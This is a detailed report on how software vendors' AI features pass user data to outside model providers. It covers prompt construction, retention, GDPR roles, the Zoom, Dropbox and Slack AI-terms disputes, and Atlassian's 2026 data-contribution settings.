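# How software vendors' AI features pass user data to outside model providers

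## How an AI feature sends user data to an outside model provider

Many software products now include features that summarise documents, draft replies or answer questions about stored files. These features run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The software vendor often does not own the model and pays another company to run it. In that case, when someone uses the feature, the software sends text to the other company's computers, which send back an answer. The text sent can include support tickets, emails, contracts, therapy journals or anything else the software holds.

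This report uses fixed terms for the parties involved, because everyday words like "customer" and "user" are ambiguous. The vendor is the company that provides the software, such as Zendesk, which sells software for customer support desks. The customer is the person or organisation that has the contract with the vendor. A user works in the software, often as an employee of the customer with no say over the software's settings. A non-user is someone whose data is in the software although they never signed up to it, such as a person who emails a support desk. The model provider is the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

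Users may start using an AI feature without knowing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives two examples in its guide *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, last reviewed in August 2026. Grammarly was a grammar checker for years before it gradually became an AI product that collects much of what people type while using it. Adobe Acrobat, originally a PDF reader, now has AI features that can lead someone to send a private document to a cloud service by accident.

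### What happens after a click on "summarise"

When a support worker clicks "summarise" on a ticket, the browser needs to send the vendor's server little more than the ticket number. The server can then fetch the ticket's text and send it to the model provider. Zendesk shows developers how to build a tool like this with a script that takes a ticket number, fetches and combines every public comment on the ticket, and uses OpenAI to write a summary. In a table of its AI features, Zendesk also describes its built-in ticket summaries as a recap of all public comments so far and lists OpenAI as the model supplier.

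Engineers call the text sent to the model a prompt, and vendors commonly build it from a template with blanks. *Follow the Prompt Journey*, a lesson in a training course from the business-software company Salesforce, describes a fictional support worker called Jessica at a credit card company. Her template opens with instructions to the model. The server then fills in the client's name, Dennis Maxfield, along with his company, his street address in San Francisco, his five years as a customer, his question about upgrading his card, and a passage on credit scores that a search has pulled from the help articles. Jessica typed none of this for the model, and she cannot see the template.

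Salesforce says the search follows existing permissions, so the prompt draws only on records that Jessica could already open. It also says the retrieved data "doesn't contain any private information", which seems inconsistent with the name and address in its own example.

A longer ticket makes a much bigger prompt. If a ticket had 14 comments of 120 words each and an attached PDF of 1,200 words, and the feature added two help-article passages of 300 words each, 50 words from the customer record and 150 words of instructions, the prompt would total 3,680 words. The support worker would only have clicked once. Zendesk mentions only public comments as the input to its summaries, so this example assumes a more ambitious feature that also sends the attachment and articles. But even the comments come largely from a non-user, and an attachment may concern someone who has never contacted the support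 desk.

The vendor may remove some details from the prompt before sending it. Salesforce's server can replace names, companies, addresses and card details with numbered placeholders, then restore the real values when the answer returns. This de-identification has gaps. Jessica has to ask her administrator whether masking is on, and when Salesforce wrote the lesson, it had disabled masking for "agents", its more autonomous AI assistants. Masking also works only on details that software can recognise, so a customer who describes an unusual illness or a dispute with a named employer's rival may still be identifiable from the story. Zendesk says that all conversation content for its generative replies feature goes to OpenAI after a "sanitization process" to minimise personal data, which is a fairly careful claim because it doesn't promise to remove all of it.

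Some vendors send the prompt through a gateway before it reaches the model provider. The gateway counts requests, tracks costs and keeps logs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a gateway service with logging on by default. Developers can now choose to log only metadata, such as the model's name and the cost, according to Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026). Otherwise, the log also keeps the full text of requests and answers.

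Other vendors use a routing service, which picks among many model providers. OpenRouter, one such service, says that prompts pass through "multiple touchpoints". It stores prompts only if the customer opts in, or in limited cases involving child abuse material or, with some models, abuse prevention. The model providers have their own retention policies. Customers can tell OpenRouter to avoid providers that train on prompts, but the company warns that this setting doesn't affect what OpenRouter itself does with prompts.

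A vendor can also reach a model through a large cloud platform. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models this way, and retained prompts can then stay with the cloud company instead of the model's developer. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy for its most capable models, prompts retained through Amazon's Bedrock service stay with Amazon, and those retained through Google's platform stay with Google.

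Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey* describes what happens after the model returns a draft reply. Salesforce's software scores the draft for toxic language on a scale from 0 to 1, restores the masked names and shows the result to the user, who can accept, edit or ignore it and give it a thumbs up or down. Salesforce then keeps an audit trail containing the prompt, the original unfiltered response, the scores and the feedback, although OpenAI stores nothing under its agreement with Salesforce.

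Suggested replies also refresh each time Jessica's client writes. If every prompt includes the conversation so far, and the client writes ten messages, the model provider receives the first message of the chat ten times.

It is hard to tell from Zendesk's published information which company ran the model for a given ticket. In Zendesk's undated feature table, OpenAI is the provider for every feature. But Zendesk's list of outside companies that process its customers' personal data, in the version that took effect for existing customers on August 15, 2026, has seven companies under generative AI. They are OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, ElevenLabs, Baseten, Fireworks and Groq. The last three host open-weight models, whose parameters the developer has released for others to run. The table may be older than the list. The arrangement can also change quickly, since Zendesk can evaluate, test and deploy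 a new model in under 24 hours, according to an OpenAI customer story.

The same list includes Datadog for logging and Sentry for error monitoring across all of Zendesk's services. Whether these two companies receive ticket text depends on what Zendesk's engineers write to the logs, which the list does not show.

### How long the copies last

Suppose the support worker clicks "summarise" on December 1, 2026, and the prompt passes through a gateway. The table's figures for the vendor and the gateway are invented, but the 30-day and two-year retention periods match real terms. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic commits to deleting business customers' API inputs and outputs (data exchanged directly between software and the model) within 30 days, but it keeps content for up to two years if its classifiers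 flag it as a violation of its usage policy.

| Who holds a copy | Assumed retention | Last date |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, ordinary log | 30 days | December 31, 2026 |
| Gateway operator, request log | 60 days | January 30, 2027 |
| Vendor, audit log | 90 days | March 1, 2027 |
| Model provider, if its classifiers flag the request | 2 years | December 1, 2028 |

The table leaves out the ticket itself, which stays in the product for as long as the customer keeps it. It also assumes that nobody saves the summary, there are no backups and no court orders anyone to preserve anything.

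If nothing gets flagged, the last copy is the vendor's, which disappears on March 1, 2027. Suppose the vendor now negotiates zero data retention, an arrangement under which the model provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions. This removes the provider's ordinary copy, so one fewer company can leak the data or hand it over. But the last copy would still disappear on the same date unless the vendor also kept its own log for less time. The gateway's 60 days would then become the limit.

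A flag pushes the text's deletion date back by 21 months. Anthropic may also keep the classifier's scores for flagged text for up to seven years, here until December 2033, even after the text itself is deleted.

The last copy lasts until the longest retention period in the chain has passed, counted from the date of the request. Each new request restarts the count. If a colleague summarises the same ticket again on December 20, the feature sends a new prompt containing all the old comments, and the vendor's last copy now lasts until March 20. Deleting the ticket in the product may not remove any of these copies, because they are stored in separate systems.

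### Sending, keeping, reading and training

Four things can happen to a prompt, and companies and their critics often misunderstand each other because they don't distinguish between them. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. It requires sending the data but does not by itself change the model. Retention means keeping prompts and outputs after returning the answer. Human review means a person at one of the companies reads them. Training means using the data to change a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

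OpenAI's terms for developers treat training and retention separately. Since March 1, 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. It still keeps abuse logs for 30 days by default. Some functions also store "application state," the data a feature needs to work. The Conversations function keeps content until the developer deletes it, and the Responses function stores answers for at least 30 days by default. So two vendors could use the same OpenAI model and make the same promise about training, yet leave quite different copies of user data with OpenAI because their engineers called different functions.

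A provider can retain data without anyone reading it. Under one arrangement, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Anthropic's policy for its most capable models, staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in cases such as an automated flag for potential harm, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Even for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for manual review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material.

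The promise "We do not train on your data" therefore covers only one of the four questions. A company can make it truthfully while storing every prompt for a month and having staff read the flagged ones. The promise is still worth having, because the company deletes its logs when the month ends, but nobody can remove one customer's tickets from a trained model.

A promise not to train on customer data may cover the outside provider but not the vendor itself. In a 2024 version of its page on AI data use, Zendesk stated that the third-party models behind its generative features do not train on customer data. The same page described how Zendesk prepares customer data to train its own models, including ones that other customers could use. Zendesk leaves out fields such as usernames and email addresses, runs an algorithm to remove certain identifying information from the remaining free text, and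 converts the result into numbers with a tool called a tokenizer. It describes those numbers as unreadable to a human without the matching tokenizer. The conversion adds little protection against anyone who has that tokenizer, so privacy depends mostly on removing the identifiers.

Zendesk's position is consistent because the outside provider runs a general model and learns nothing from the tickets, while Zendesk has its own reasons to learn from them, such as sorting incoming tickets by topic. The companion app Replika makes a similar distinction. *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 25 mental health and life-coaching apps, reports that Replika's privacy policy rules out training third-party models on users' messages but allows Replika to train its own safety algorithms on anonymised portions of them. A user who remembers only the ban on third-party training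 may wrongly assume that Replika doesn't use their messages for training either.

### Who is responsible under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns legal roles to the companies in this chain. The official text on EUR-Lex defines a controller as whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data, alone or with others. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In Jessica's case, the credit card company is the controller and Salesforce is its processor. OpenAI, which Salesforce hires for part of the work, is what the industry calls a subprocessor, though the regulation's term is "another processor". A gateway operator that handles the prompts would also be a subprocessor. When an individual downloads an app for private use, there is usually no employer in the middle, and the vendor is the controller.

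Article 28 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) governs the relationship between a data controller and its processors. The controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection, and must have a binding written contract with each, called a data processing agreement. The agreement must state what data the processor handles, for how long and for what purpose. It must also require the processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, delete or return the data when the service ends, and submit to audits.

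A processor must get the controller's written authorisation before bringing in a subprocessor. The authorisation can be specific, where the controller approves a particular company, or general, where the controller agrees in advance that the processor may hire others. Under a general authorisation, the processor must tell the controller about any addition or replacement so that the controller can object. The contract determines how much notice the controller gets and what an objection achieves.

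The processor must also impose the same data protection obligations on the subprocessor by contract. If the subprocessor breaks them, the processor "shall remain fully liable" to the controller. Suppose the credit card company's agreement with its vendor allows a model provider to keep prompts for 30 days, and the provider keeps them for 60. The card company can hold its vendor responsible and does not have to pursue the provider, with which it has no contract. This gives the vendor a strong reason to know what its provider does with the data.

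The model provider can in turn pass user data to other companies. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, customers give OpenAI general authorisation to use the subprocessors it lists. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in its Opinion 22/2024 that controllers should have the identity of every processor and subprocessor readily available at all times, however low the risk.

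A processor that starts deciding for itself why and how to use the data counts as a controller for that use. A vendor that trains its own models on tickets to improve a product for all its customers appears to be pursuing its own purpose, and would then need its own legal basis, unless the customer's instructions cover the training. Whether the vendor is a processor or a controller for the training depends on the contract wording and the facts.

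All of these notices go from processor to controller. Article 28 gives neither Jessica nor Dennis Maxfield a right to learn which model provider receives their data. Articles 13 to 15 require the controller to tell people who receives their data and how long it will be stored. A processor counts as a recipient, so this duty covers the model provider. But the controller's notice may name either the recipients or only the "categories of recipients", and Dennis learns very little from a phrase like "IT service providers". If the data came from somebody else, as when another customer's ticket mentions a person, the controller need not notify that person if doing so would take disproportionate effort. The person can still ask under the right of access, but is unlikely to do so without suspecting that the controller has their data.

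### Three ways a flow can be hidden

People use "hidden" for data flows that vary considerably in seriousness. In the clearest case, the vendor has not disclosed the flow anywhere. Georgiou and colleagues found an example by watching network traffic. The coaching app Rocky sends the text of each coaching message to Amazon's speech service, Polly, to turn it into audio, but Rocky's privacy policy mentions neither Amazon nor speech synthesis.

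The journaling app Rosebud names OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq in its policy, but the app downloads a list of models that includes Google's Gemma. The list does not prove that journal entries reach Google, because Gemma is an open-weight model that other companies can host.

A flow can also be buried, meaning that the company has published it, but in a document that nobody gets an alert about. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of leading model providers' privacy policies, found that nearly every provider's secondary policies covered data practices missing from its main one. Vendors usually disclose such flows in a list of subprocessors on a support website. The duty to announce changes helps only in part, since it applies to new companies. If Zendesk moved a feature from OpenAI to Groq, it would have no addition to announce, because both are already on its list.

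Sometimes the vendor tells its customer where the data goes, but nobody tells the people whose data it is. Zendesk's page on generative replies says that support transcripts can contain end users' personal data and that their content goes to OpenAI, but its readers are the administrators who buy and configure the software. Someone writing to a shop about a late parcel has no reason to know that the shop uses Zendesk, let alone to look up Zendesk's suppliers. The vendor may have done everything Article 28 requires, and the person who wrote the message still can't see where it goes. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that apps built on other companies' models add a layer of opacity, and that the people whose data is at stake typically have no way to know about the sharing or control it.

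Of the 25 apps that Georgiou and colleagues studied in July and August 2026, 14 disclosed in their privacy policies that third-party AI providers process user data, but only five named the providers. The others used vague terms like "AI services". Their users know that an outside provider receives their data, but cannot look up that provider's retention terms.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Georgiou and colleagues typed a marker phrase, PURPLE-CANARY-1234, into the apps and looked for it in the traffic leaving the phone. In the five apps where they could both enter the phrase and decrypt the traffic, it went to the app's own servers. They could not see what, if anything, those servers sent on to a model provider. They could see Rocky's speech calls only because the app made them from the phone. Such a test cannot detect calls that a vendor makes to its model provider from its own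 server, as in the ticket example.

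## Zoom, Dropbox and Slack: customers discover AI terms after the fact, 2023–2024

Outsiders usually cannot see what a vendor's server sends to a model provider, so they tend to judge an AI feature by the vendor's terms and settings. In 2023 and 2024, customers of Zoom (video meetings), Dropbox (file storage) and Slack (workplace chat) noticed wording about AI that each company had published at least two months earlier. Many concluded that the company was training AI on their calls, files or messages. The companies denied the most alarming versions of this claim. Their denials were fairly convincing, but customers could not check what happened on the companies' servers.

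### Zoom, August 2023

On March 31, 2023, Zoom added AI to the purposes for which it could use customers' content, according to FunnyMonkey, a website that compared versions of the terms. In the version dated July 27, section 10.4 gave Zoom a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable, and transferable license" to "Customer Content", which includes what people say, type and share in meetings. Zoom could use this content to provide the service and for marketing, product development, "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing" and other purposes. The section did not require Zoom to ask first. A different clause covered "Service Generated Data", such as telemetry and diagnostics, which Zoom claimed as its own and could use to train algorithms.

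Few people noticed the terms until August 6, when the technology site Stack Diary published an article about them. Pixel Envy's *Zoom's Machine Learning Backlash* quotes a passage in which Stack Diary cites Zoom's rights over service-generated data and concludes that Zoom could train on customer content without offering an opt-out. Stack Diary confused two kinds of data, but its conclusion was right because section 10.4 did cover customer content. A day later, SiliconANGLE's *Zoom clarifies its AI data collection practices* (2023) wrongly reported that the permission to train excluded video, audio and chat.

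Zoom began replying that Sunday. "This is opt-in," its chief operating officer, Aparna Bawa, wrote on the forum Hacker News, Quartz reported. On Monday its chief product officer, Smita Hashim, wrote in Zoom's original blog post that section 10.4 let the company provide services such as meeting recordings without questions about usage rights. Her example of machine learning was software that scans webinar invitations for spam and fraud. In *Zoom's Changes Cause Confusion on When Data Is Used To Train AI*, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group guessed that this meant running an already trained filter on the invitations, which would be inference rather than training.

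The opt-in that Bawa mentioned applied to two generative features, which Zoom (2023) had released as free trials on June 5. Meeting Summary ran on Zoom's own language models, while Chat Compose used OpenAI's technology to draft messages based on a chat thread. An administrator had to turn on each feature and decide whether to share content with Zoom, which promised that the content would not be used to train third-party models.

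The administrator's decision also affected people who had no part in it. FunnyMonkey pointed out that a host who enabled sharing did so for every attendee, including people in no position to object. Sharing could also let people outside the meeting read the transcript. Safety Net's *Leave the Meeting*, a guide for advocates who work with abuse survivors, quotes Zoom documentation that allowed the company to keep shared data for up to 18 months for automated processing, and longer for manual review by employees or contractors. Safety Net advised advocates to refuse to join meetings with these features on if anyone might discuss confidential information.

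Zoom revised its terms twice that week. On the morning of August 7, FunnyMonkey argued that Hashim's post only described the product's interface, which Zoom could change without notice, and that a binding promise belonged in the terms. The same day, Zoom added a sentence promising not to train its AI models on "audio, video or chat Customer Content" without consent. Zoom left the licence above it unchanged, as Aaron Sankin (2023) of the news site The Markup noted. The new sentence did not cover attachments, shared screens or whiteboards, and an administrator could give the "consent" by ticking a box.

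Hashim presented Zoom's March change to its terms as an effort to be more transparent, but chief executive Eric Yuan blamed "a process failure" in a statement that Washington State University reproduces in *Zoom Terms of Service Explained* and dates to August 9. Yuan wrote that several customers had opted in to sharing, but that Zoom had not trained any AI models on customer content and never would. On August 11, Zoom put a broader promise in the terms, which removed the option to consent. According to its edited blog post, *How Zoom's terms of service and practices apply to AI features* (2023), Zoom does not use audio, video, chat, screen sharing, attachments or similar content to train its own or third-party models.

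No evidence emerged that Zoom had secretly trained AI on people's calls, although BigDATAwire reported as fact later that month that it had. The critics were right that the terms allowed it, but enterprises, schools and healthcare organisations that bought directly from Zoom had separate contracts instead. Boise State University's *Zoom is not using your university data to train AI* (2023) told staff that the university's own agreement took precedence.

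The argument was mostly about training, so Chat Compose's use of OpenAI got less attention. Zoom then came to rely more on outside providers. In autumn 2023 it launched AI Companion, a larger set of features that it said would combine its own models with Meta's Llama 2 and models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Zoom's current guide to its AI features, *Data Governance and Privacy*, OpenAI and Anthropic may process customer content but do not keep it, except in limited cases such as detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material. Zoom also offers a configuration that sends an account's requests only to models that Zoom hosts.

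Zoom's August 2023 promise not to train AI on customer content is still in its contract. A copy of the terms in a British government procurement file from January 2026 carries the effective date August 11, 2023. The terms on Zoom's website keep the perpetual licence but restrict it to "Permitted Uses", such as providing the service or following the customer's instructions. The promise does not cover service-generated data, which Zoom still owns. It is also weaker than Yuan's "never", because Zoom states only that it "does not use" the content, and another section of the terms lets Zoom change them.

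### Dropbox, December 2023

The Dropbox dispute was about a switch in the account settings labelled "Third-party AI". Beside it, Dropbox offered AI from partners it had vetted but did not name. It stated that "Your data is never used to train their internal models" and that the data would be deleted from the partners' servers within 30 days. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *The AI trust crisis*, reported finding the switch on, though he had never touched it.

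Dropbox had disclosed this default in an October FAQ, according to CNBC's *How to stop Dropbox from sharing your personal files with OpenAI* (2023). The default depended on where the customer lived. Pixel Envy's *The 'A.I.' Trust Crisis* found that people in the European Economic Area and the UK had to opt in, and that Dropbox's page was inconsistent about Canada.

The writer Winifred Burton posted about the Dropbox setting on Bluesky on December 12, and Karla Ortiz, a frequent critic of AI, spread the news on X, according to Slashdot's *Dropbox Spooks Users With New AI Features That Send Data To OpenAI* (2023). Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, urged people to turn it off.

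On Wednesday, Dropbox's chief executive, Drew Houston, apologised for the confusion. He said that the switch controlled whether the AI features were available, and that no setting "automatically or passively sends any Dropbox customer data" to an outside AI service. Dropbox also said in an FAQ dated December 13, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, that files went to a third party only when someone chose to use an AI feature. CNBC reported that OpenAI could then keep the files for up to 30 days.

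By this account, leaving the switch on sent nothing to OpenAI unless the customer used the features. Customers who used them could not always tell what they were sending. Willison described a feature that answers questions by searching stored text for passages and adding them to the prompt. When such a search covers several files, the customer may not know in advance which files the passages will come from.

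In *OpenAI Is Not Training on Your Dropbox Documents*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the rumour of OpenAI training on everyone's Dropbox files "seems not to be true". But people had good reason to dislike having the switch on by default, because a single click could then put a private document on the servers of a company they had never dealt with. Pixel Envy argued that the switch protected people, since turning it off blocked the AI features, but that Dropbox had labelled it poorly. It also pointed out that customers could not confirm that OpenAI deleted a document after a month.

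Dropbox's wording about consent added to the confusion. The company had promised in its AI principles not to train AI models on customer data "without consent", but it had switched on this AI setting itself. Willison wondered whether this counted as consent to training and concluded that it probably didn't. Houston's explanation supports that reading. The text beside the switch ruled out training by outside partners but not by Dropbox, so customers had to look elsewhere to learn what Dropbox might do with its own models. The text also named no partner, so Dropbox could have replaced OpenAI with another company without changing it.

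Besides the apology and the FAQ, customers could see a strange change to the setting itself. Willison's link to it stopped working within four hours of publication, and Benzinga's *Dropbox CEO denies sharing user data with OpenAI* reported in its headline that the option to disable AI search was now hidden. Whatever the reason, this made it harder for worried customers to turn the feature off, as critics had told them to do.

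### Slack, May 2024

Slack, which belongs to Salesforce, said on its public *Privacy Principles* page for machine learning that its systems analysed customers' data, including "messages, content, and files", to develop AI and machine-learning models. Slack included every customer by default. To opt out, a workspace owner had to email Slack with a set subject line and wait for a reply, and an ordinary employee could only ask the owner to do it. The opt-out was free, whereas some choices that the software company Atlassian later offered depended on the customer's plan.

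The Stack's *Slack is scraping your messages and files to train AI by default* found identical wording in archived copies of the page from as early as October 2023. The Stack, itself a Slack customer, did not recall any clear notice. The page became notorious in mid-May 2024, after Corey Quinn, an executive at the Duckbill Group, posted about it on X (Devlin, 2024, *Slack Updates AI Principles After Customer Data Training Uproar*).

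Slack answered in a post. Stanford University's *Slack's Data Privacy* (2024) dates the post to May 17, but the copy on Slack's website now shows April 7, 2025. Slack admitted that its principles had been unclear and distinguished two kinds of model. It trains its own ranking and recommendation models, which order search results and suggest channels and emoji. Slack AI, then a paid add-on that wrote summaries and answers, used language models from other companies. Slack said it trained no language models on customer data.

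Slack also said that its ranking models "do not access" the content of messages, which seems to conflict with a page about analysing "messages, content, and files". Slack's software probably reads the messages and passes only numbers to the model in training. For example, if someone writes "We won the contract!", a separate model, which Slack did not train on messages, could classify this as celebratory. Slack's model would then suggest an emoji based on how often people in that workspace use it for celebratory messages. For search, the numbers include how often people have clicked on a message and how many words it shares with the query. This is much less invasive than training a language model on the messages, but software still has to process the text to produce some of the numbers.

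If Slack's account is accurate, people who thought it was training Slack AI on their messages were wrong. Even the original page ruled out any widely shared model that could "learn, memorize, or be able to reproduce" customer data, which would exclude most language models trained on messages. But Quinn was right that Slack used customers' data to develop models unless they opted out. Slack defended this default by saying that its safeguards were strong and that the models would get worse if many customers opted out.

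Slack AI also sent less data to outsiders than the Dropbox features did. According to the revised *Privacy Principles*, Slack ran the language models on its own infrastructure at Amazon Web Services, where the companies that developed the models had no access to customer data. Slack said the data "never leaves Slack's trust boundary", which evidently includes computers that Amazon owns.

Slack kept the default and the email opt-out. It changed the page to exclude generative models, and has since reworded some of its promises, as a 2026 copy of the *Privacy Principles* shows.

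| Subject | Revised page after the dispute | 2026 copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training generative models on customer data | Slack does not do it | Slack does not do it and would need the customer's opt-in consent |
| Models shared across customers | Cannot "learn, memorize, or be able to reproduce" customer data | Cannot "reproduce" customer data |
| Search models | Do not learn from the text of queries or results | Cannot reproduce the query or result |
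| Who cannot see content during development | "Slack" | "Slack employees" |

The last change probably makes the wording more accurate, since Slack's systems handle the content. The changes to shared models and search matter more. A model can learn from text without being able to reproduce it, so the 2026 wording would allow some training that the earlier wording excluded. The new wording is not evidence that Slack has started such training.

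Slack's other documents are not entirely consistent with its principles. In a table of features on a current help page, Slack states that no customer data trains the models shared across customers. Yet under the principles, customers can opt out of having their data train those models, which would be pointless if Slack never used it. Perhaps Slack does not count the derived numbers as customer data. Its undated supplemental terms are broader than either page and let Salesforce access customer data in Slack "to train models" for services available to the customer, and for research and development.

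### Permissions that companies do not use

Broad terms are poor evidence of what a company does. Jesse Woo, a data engineer at The Markup and former privacy lawyer, told Sankin that Zoom's licence was fairly standard and looked alarming because it listed every right separately. Webex, a rival service, said it would monitor content only for a few purposes, including to "support or improve" its services. Woo thought this could probably cover AI training too, so a customer who left Zoom for Webex because of the wording might have gained nothing.

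An analyst at the Futurum Group called the Zoom affair a "nothing burger", arguing that software companies routinely reserve rights to improve their products. Futurum discloses that it works with many technology companies, but the point about industry practice is reasonable.

An unused permission still matters, because the company can start using it without telling anyone. If Zoom had decided in July 2023 to train a model on its online customers' calls, its terms would already have allowed it. Customers would have had no new clause to notice and no way to see the training. Under the August 11 terms, Zoom would have to change the contract first or break it. Michael Tsai's *Zoom ToS Allowed Training AI on User Content With No Opt Out* (2023) quotes Schneier's warning that Zoom could go back on its promise at any time. That is true of future terms, but Zoom would have to publish the change,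 and critics could then find it.

Woo believed Zoom could have trained on whatever user data it wanted under the original terms with "essentially no legal risk". This seems too strong for Europe, because the GDPR requires a legal basis for training on people's voices, and a licence from the meeting's host does not obviously provide one for everybody else on the call. In the United States, Zoom was already under a consent order with the Federal Trade Commission after earlier privacy and security problems, as The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback* (2023) noted.

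Narrow terms also protect people only if somebody reads them. Zoom's AI clause was public for more than four months before it caused an outcry, and Slack's wording was public for at least seven months. Sankin cites research by Isabel Wagner of De Montfort University, who used machine learning to analyse the privacy policies of about 50,000 websites and found that their average length quadrupled between 1996 and 2021.

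## Atlassian: training on customer data by default, with opt-outs tied to price

On August 17, 2026, Atlassian began using data from its customers' accounts to improve its products and AI features for all customers, according to its *Data contribution FAQs*. The company makes Jira, where teams track tasks and bugs, Confluence, where they write shared documents, and Jira Service Management, which runs help desks. It has roughly 300,000 customers (Carey, 2026, *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier*). Zoom, Dropbox and Slack got into trouble over wording that few customers had noticed, but Atlassian announced its change four months ahead and built a settings page for it, so the dispute was mostly about the choices on that page.

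### What Atlassian collects

Until then, Atlassian used this data only to improve the service for the customer it came from. In an earlier copy of the FAQs, Atlassian gives the example of analysing similar content within one customer's account to improve that customer's results. Atlassian's AI terms, which took effect on October 7, 2025, were even stricter about prompts and answers, which the company promised not to use "to train or improve the AI Offerings across customers" (Atlassian, 2025).

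Atlassian's *What types of data does my organization contribute?* describes the two classes of data in the new policy. One of them, "in-app data", is what people write, such as the text of Confluence pages, the titles, descriptions and comments of Jira tasks, and the names of custom emoji.

Atlassian's "metadata" covers more than the word suggests. It includes numbers and labels that Atlassian derives from content, such as a page's readability score or the tag "sales work item". It also includes numbers that people enter in standard fields, such as the end date of a project phase or the agreed response time for a help-desk request. A third type is "common patterns", which are words and phrases that recur across many customers, such as "vacation policy" and "Recap team activity". Atlassian extracts these from search queries and results, custom settings, and conversations with Rovo, its AI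 assistant.

Most people would not expect metadata to include words they typed to a chatbot. The 2025 terms had kept these conversations out of training across customers.

The policy started with Jira, Confluence, Jira Service Management and the shared tools that come with them, including Rovo. It also covers some connectors, which bring in data from other companies' products. Atlassian does not yet use data from Loom, Trello or Bitbucket, but it plans to add settings for more products and will notify customers when it does. The policy does not cover software that customers run on their own servers.

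Atlassian began rolling out the settings on April 16, 2026 and promised to finish by May 19, 90 days before the change took effect, according to *Data practices built for responsible AI*. Administrators were to get a notice inside the product once their settings were available, but some customers first heard the news elsewhere. On April 21, Jason M_ complained on the company's forum that reports had been circulating for two days with "no word from Atlassian on the matter" (*Atlassian Enables Default Customer Data Collection to Train AI*, 2026).

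### Defaults and opt-outs by plan

The customer's plan determines both the defaults and what an administrator can change, as Atlassian's *Data contribution settings* sets out.

| Plan | Metadata | Can the customer turn it off? | In-app data | Can the customer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | On | No | On | Yes, to off |
| Standard | On | No | On | Yes, to off |
| Premium | On | No | Off | Yes, to on |
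| Enterprise | On | Yes | Off | Yes, to on |

Only the highest-paying customers can keep their metadata out of training, but every customer in the table can keep its pages and comments out. Early press reports did not clearly distinguish these two classes of data. The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* reported that only the highest-paying customers could opt out.

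Some customers contribute nothing and cannot opt in. Atlassian's *Data contribution settings availability* lists customers that manage their own encryption keys, use its Government Cloud or Isolated Cloud, or have accounts set up to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as well as "certain government and financial services customers". In the FAQs, Atlassian excludes every account associated with a government entity but includes schools and universities, even state-run ones. A public university on the Standard plan therefore contributes its staff's pages unless an administrator opts out.

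Atlassian can evidently run its products without taking metadata from a customer, since it already does so for excluded customers and for Enterprise customers that opt out. The lack of an opt-out on the other three plans therefore looks like a commercial decision.

Atlassian's opt-out is easier to use than Slack's, which required an email from the workspace owner. An administrator can change it at any time, for the whole account or for particular apps and Confluence spaces (separate areas for a team's pages). But the rules have some awkward consequences:

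- **Mixed plans.** The highest active plan in an account sets the defaults for everything in it, and trials count. A company with Confluence on Standard and a trial of Jira Premium starts with in-app data off. When the trial ends, it gets 30 days to review its settings before Atlassian applies any new ones.
- **Upgrades.** Atlassian keeps a customer's existing selections "wherever possible" when the plan changes. A Standard customer that moves to Premium for the more private default should still check the switch.
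- **Downgrades.** A customer that leaves Enterprise loses the right to refuse metadata collection. Atlassian turns it on after 30 days' notice.
- **New spaces.** Atlassian waits 30 days before using data from a newly added app, but starts on a new space the moment someone creates it. If a company leaves sharing on and excludes only its sensitive spaces, a new space for planning redundancies could contribute data before anyone excludes it. It is safer to turn sharing off for the whole account and then include chosen spaces.
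- **Turning off AI.** This doesn't stop the collection, because the two settings are independent. A company that has banned AI features for its staff may still be supplying data to improve them for others.

### What de-identification protects

Atlassian promises to de-identify and aggregate all contributed data before using it for other customers. It describes de-identification as removing information that directly identifies people, such as names and email addresses, and says it has controls against re-identification.

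The data processing agreement sets a higher standard. The version effective August 17 counts data as de-identified and aggregated only if nobody could reasonably use it to identify a person, learn something about them or link it to them (Atlassian, 2026). Removing names from ordinary writing often won't achieve this. If a help-desk ticket reads "our only night pharmacist needs remote access while she recovers from surgery", anyone who knows the hospital could work out who she is. To comply with the agreement, Atlassian would have to catch sentences like this one, but it doesn't explain on its public pages how it would do so.

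The definition also protects only individuals. An engineer might write in Jira, "Anna Keller says the pump coating fails above 60 degrees, so we'll miss the March launch and offer the Dutch distributor 12% off." De-identification would remove Anna Keller's name but leave the defect, the delay and the discount, which a competitor would care about far more.

Atlassian has a safeguard for this kind of information, but it seems to apply to only some of the data. When Atlassian extracts common patterns, it leaves out rare material that may be unique to one customer. That should remove the pump comment, since no other company is likely to have written it. But Atlassian describes this filter as going "one step further" for common patterns, which suggests that in-app data doesn't have to pass through it. Atlassian applies a similar filter when it extracts recurring phrases from in-app data, but it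 doesn't say that it discards the rest.

Aggregation may not help much either. Averaging the response times of 10,000 companies hides any single company's figure, but it is less clear what aggregating a comment means. If it means adding the comment to a large dataset, the full comment is still there. Atlassian says that its teams see contributed in-app data only after de-identification and aggregation, so staff can apparently examine the result.

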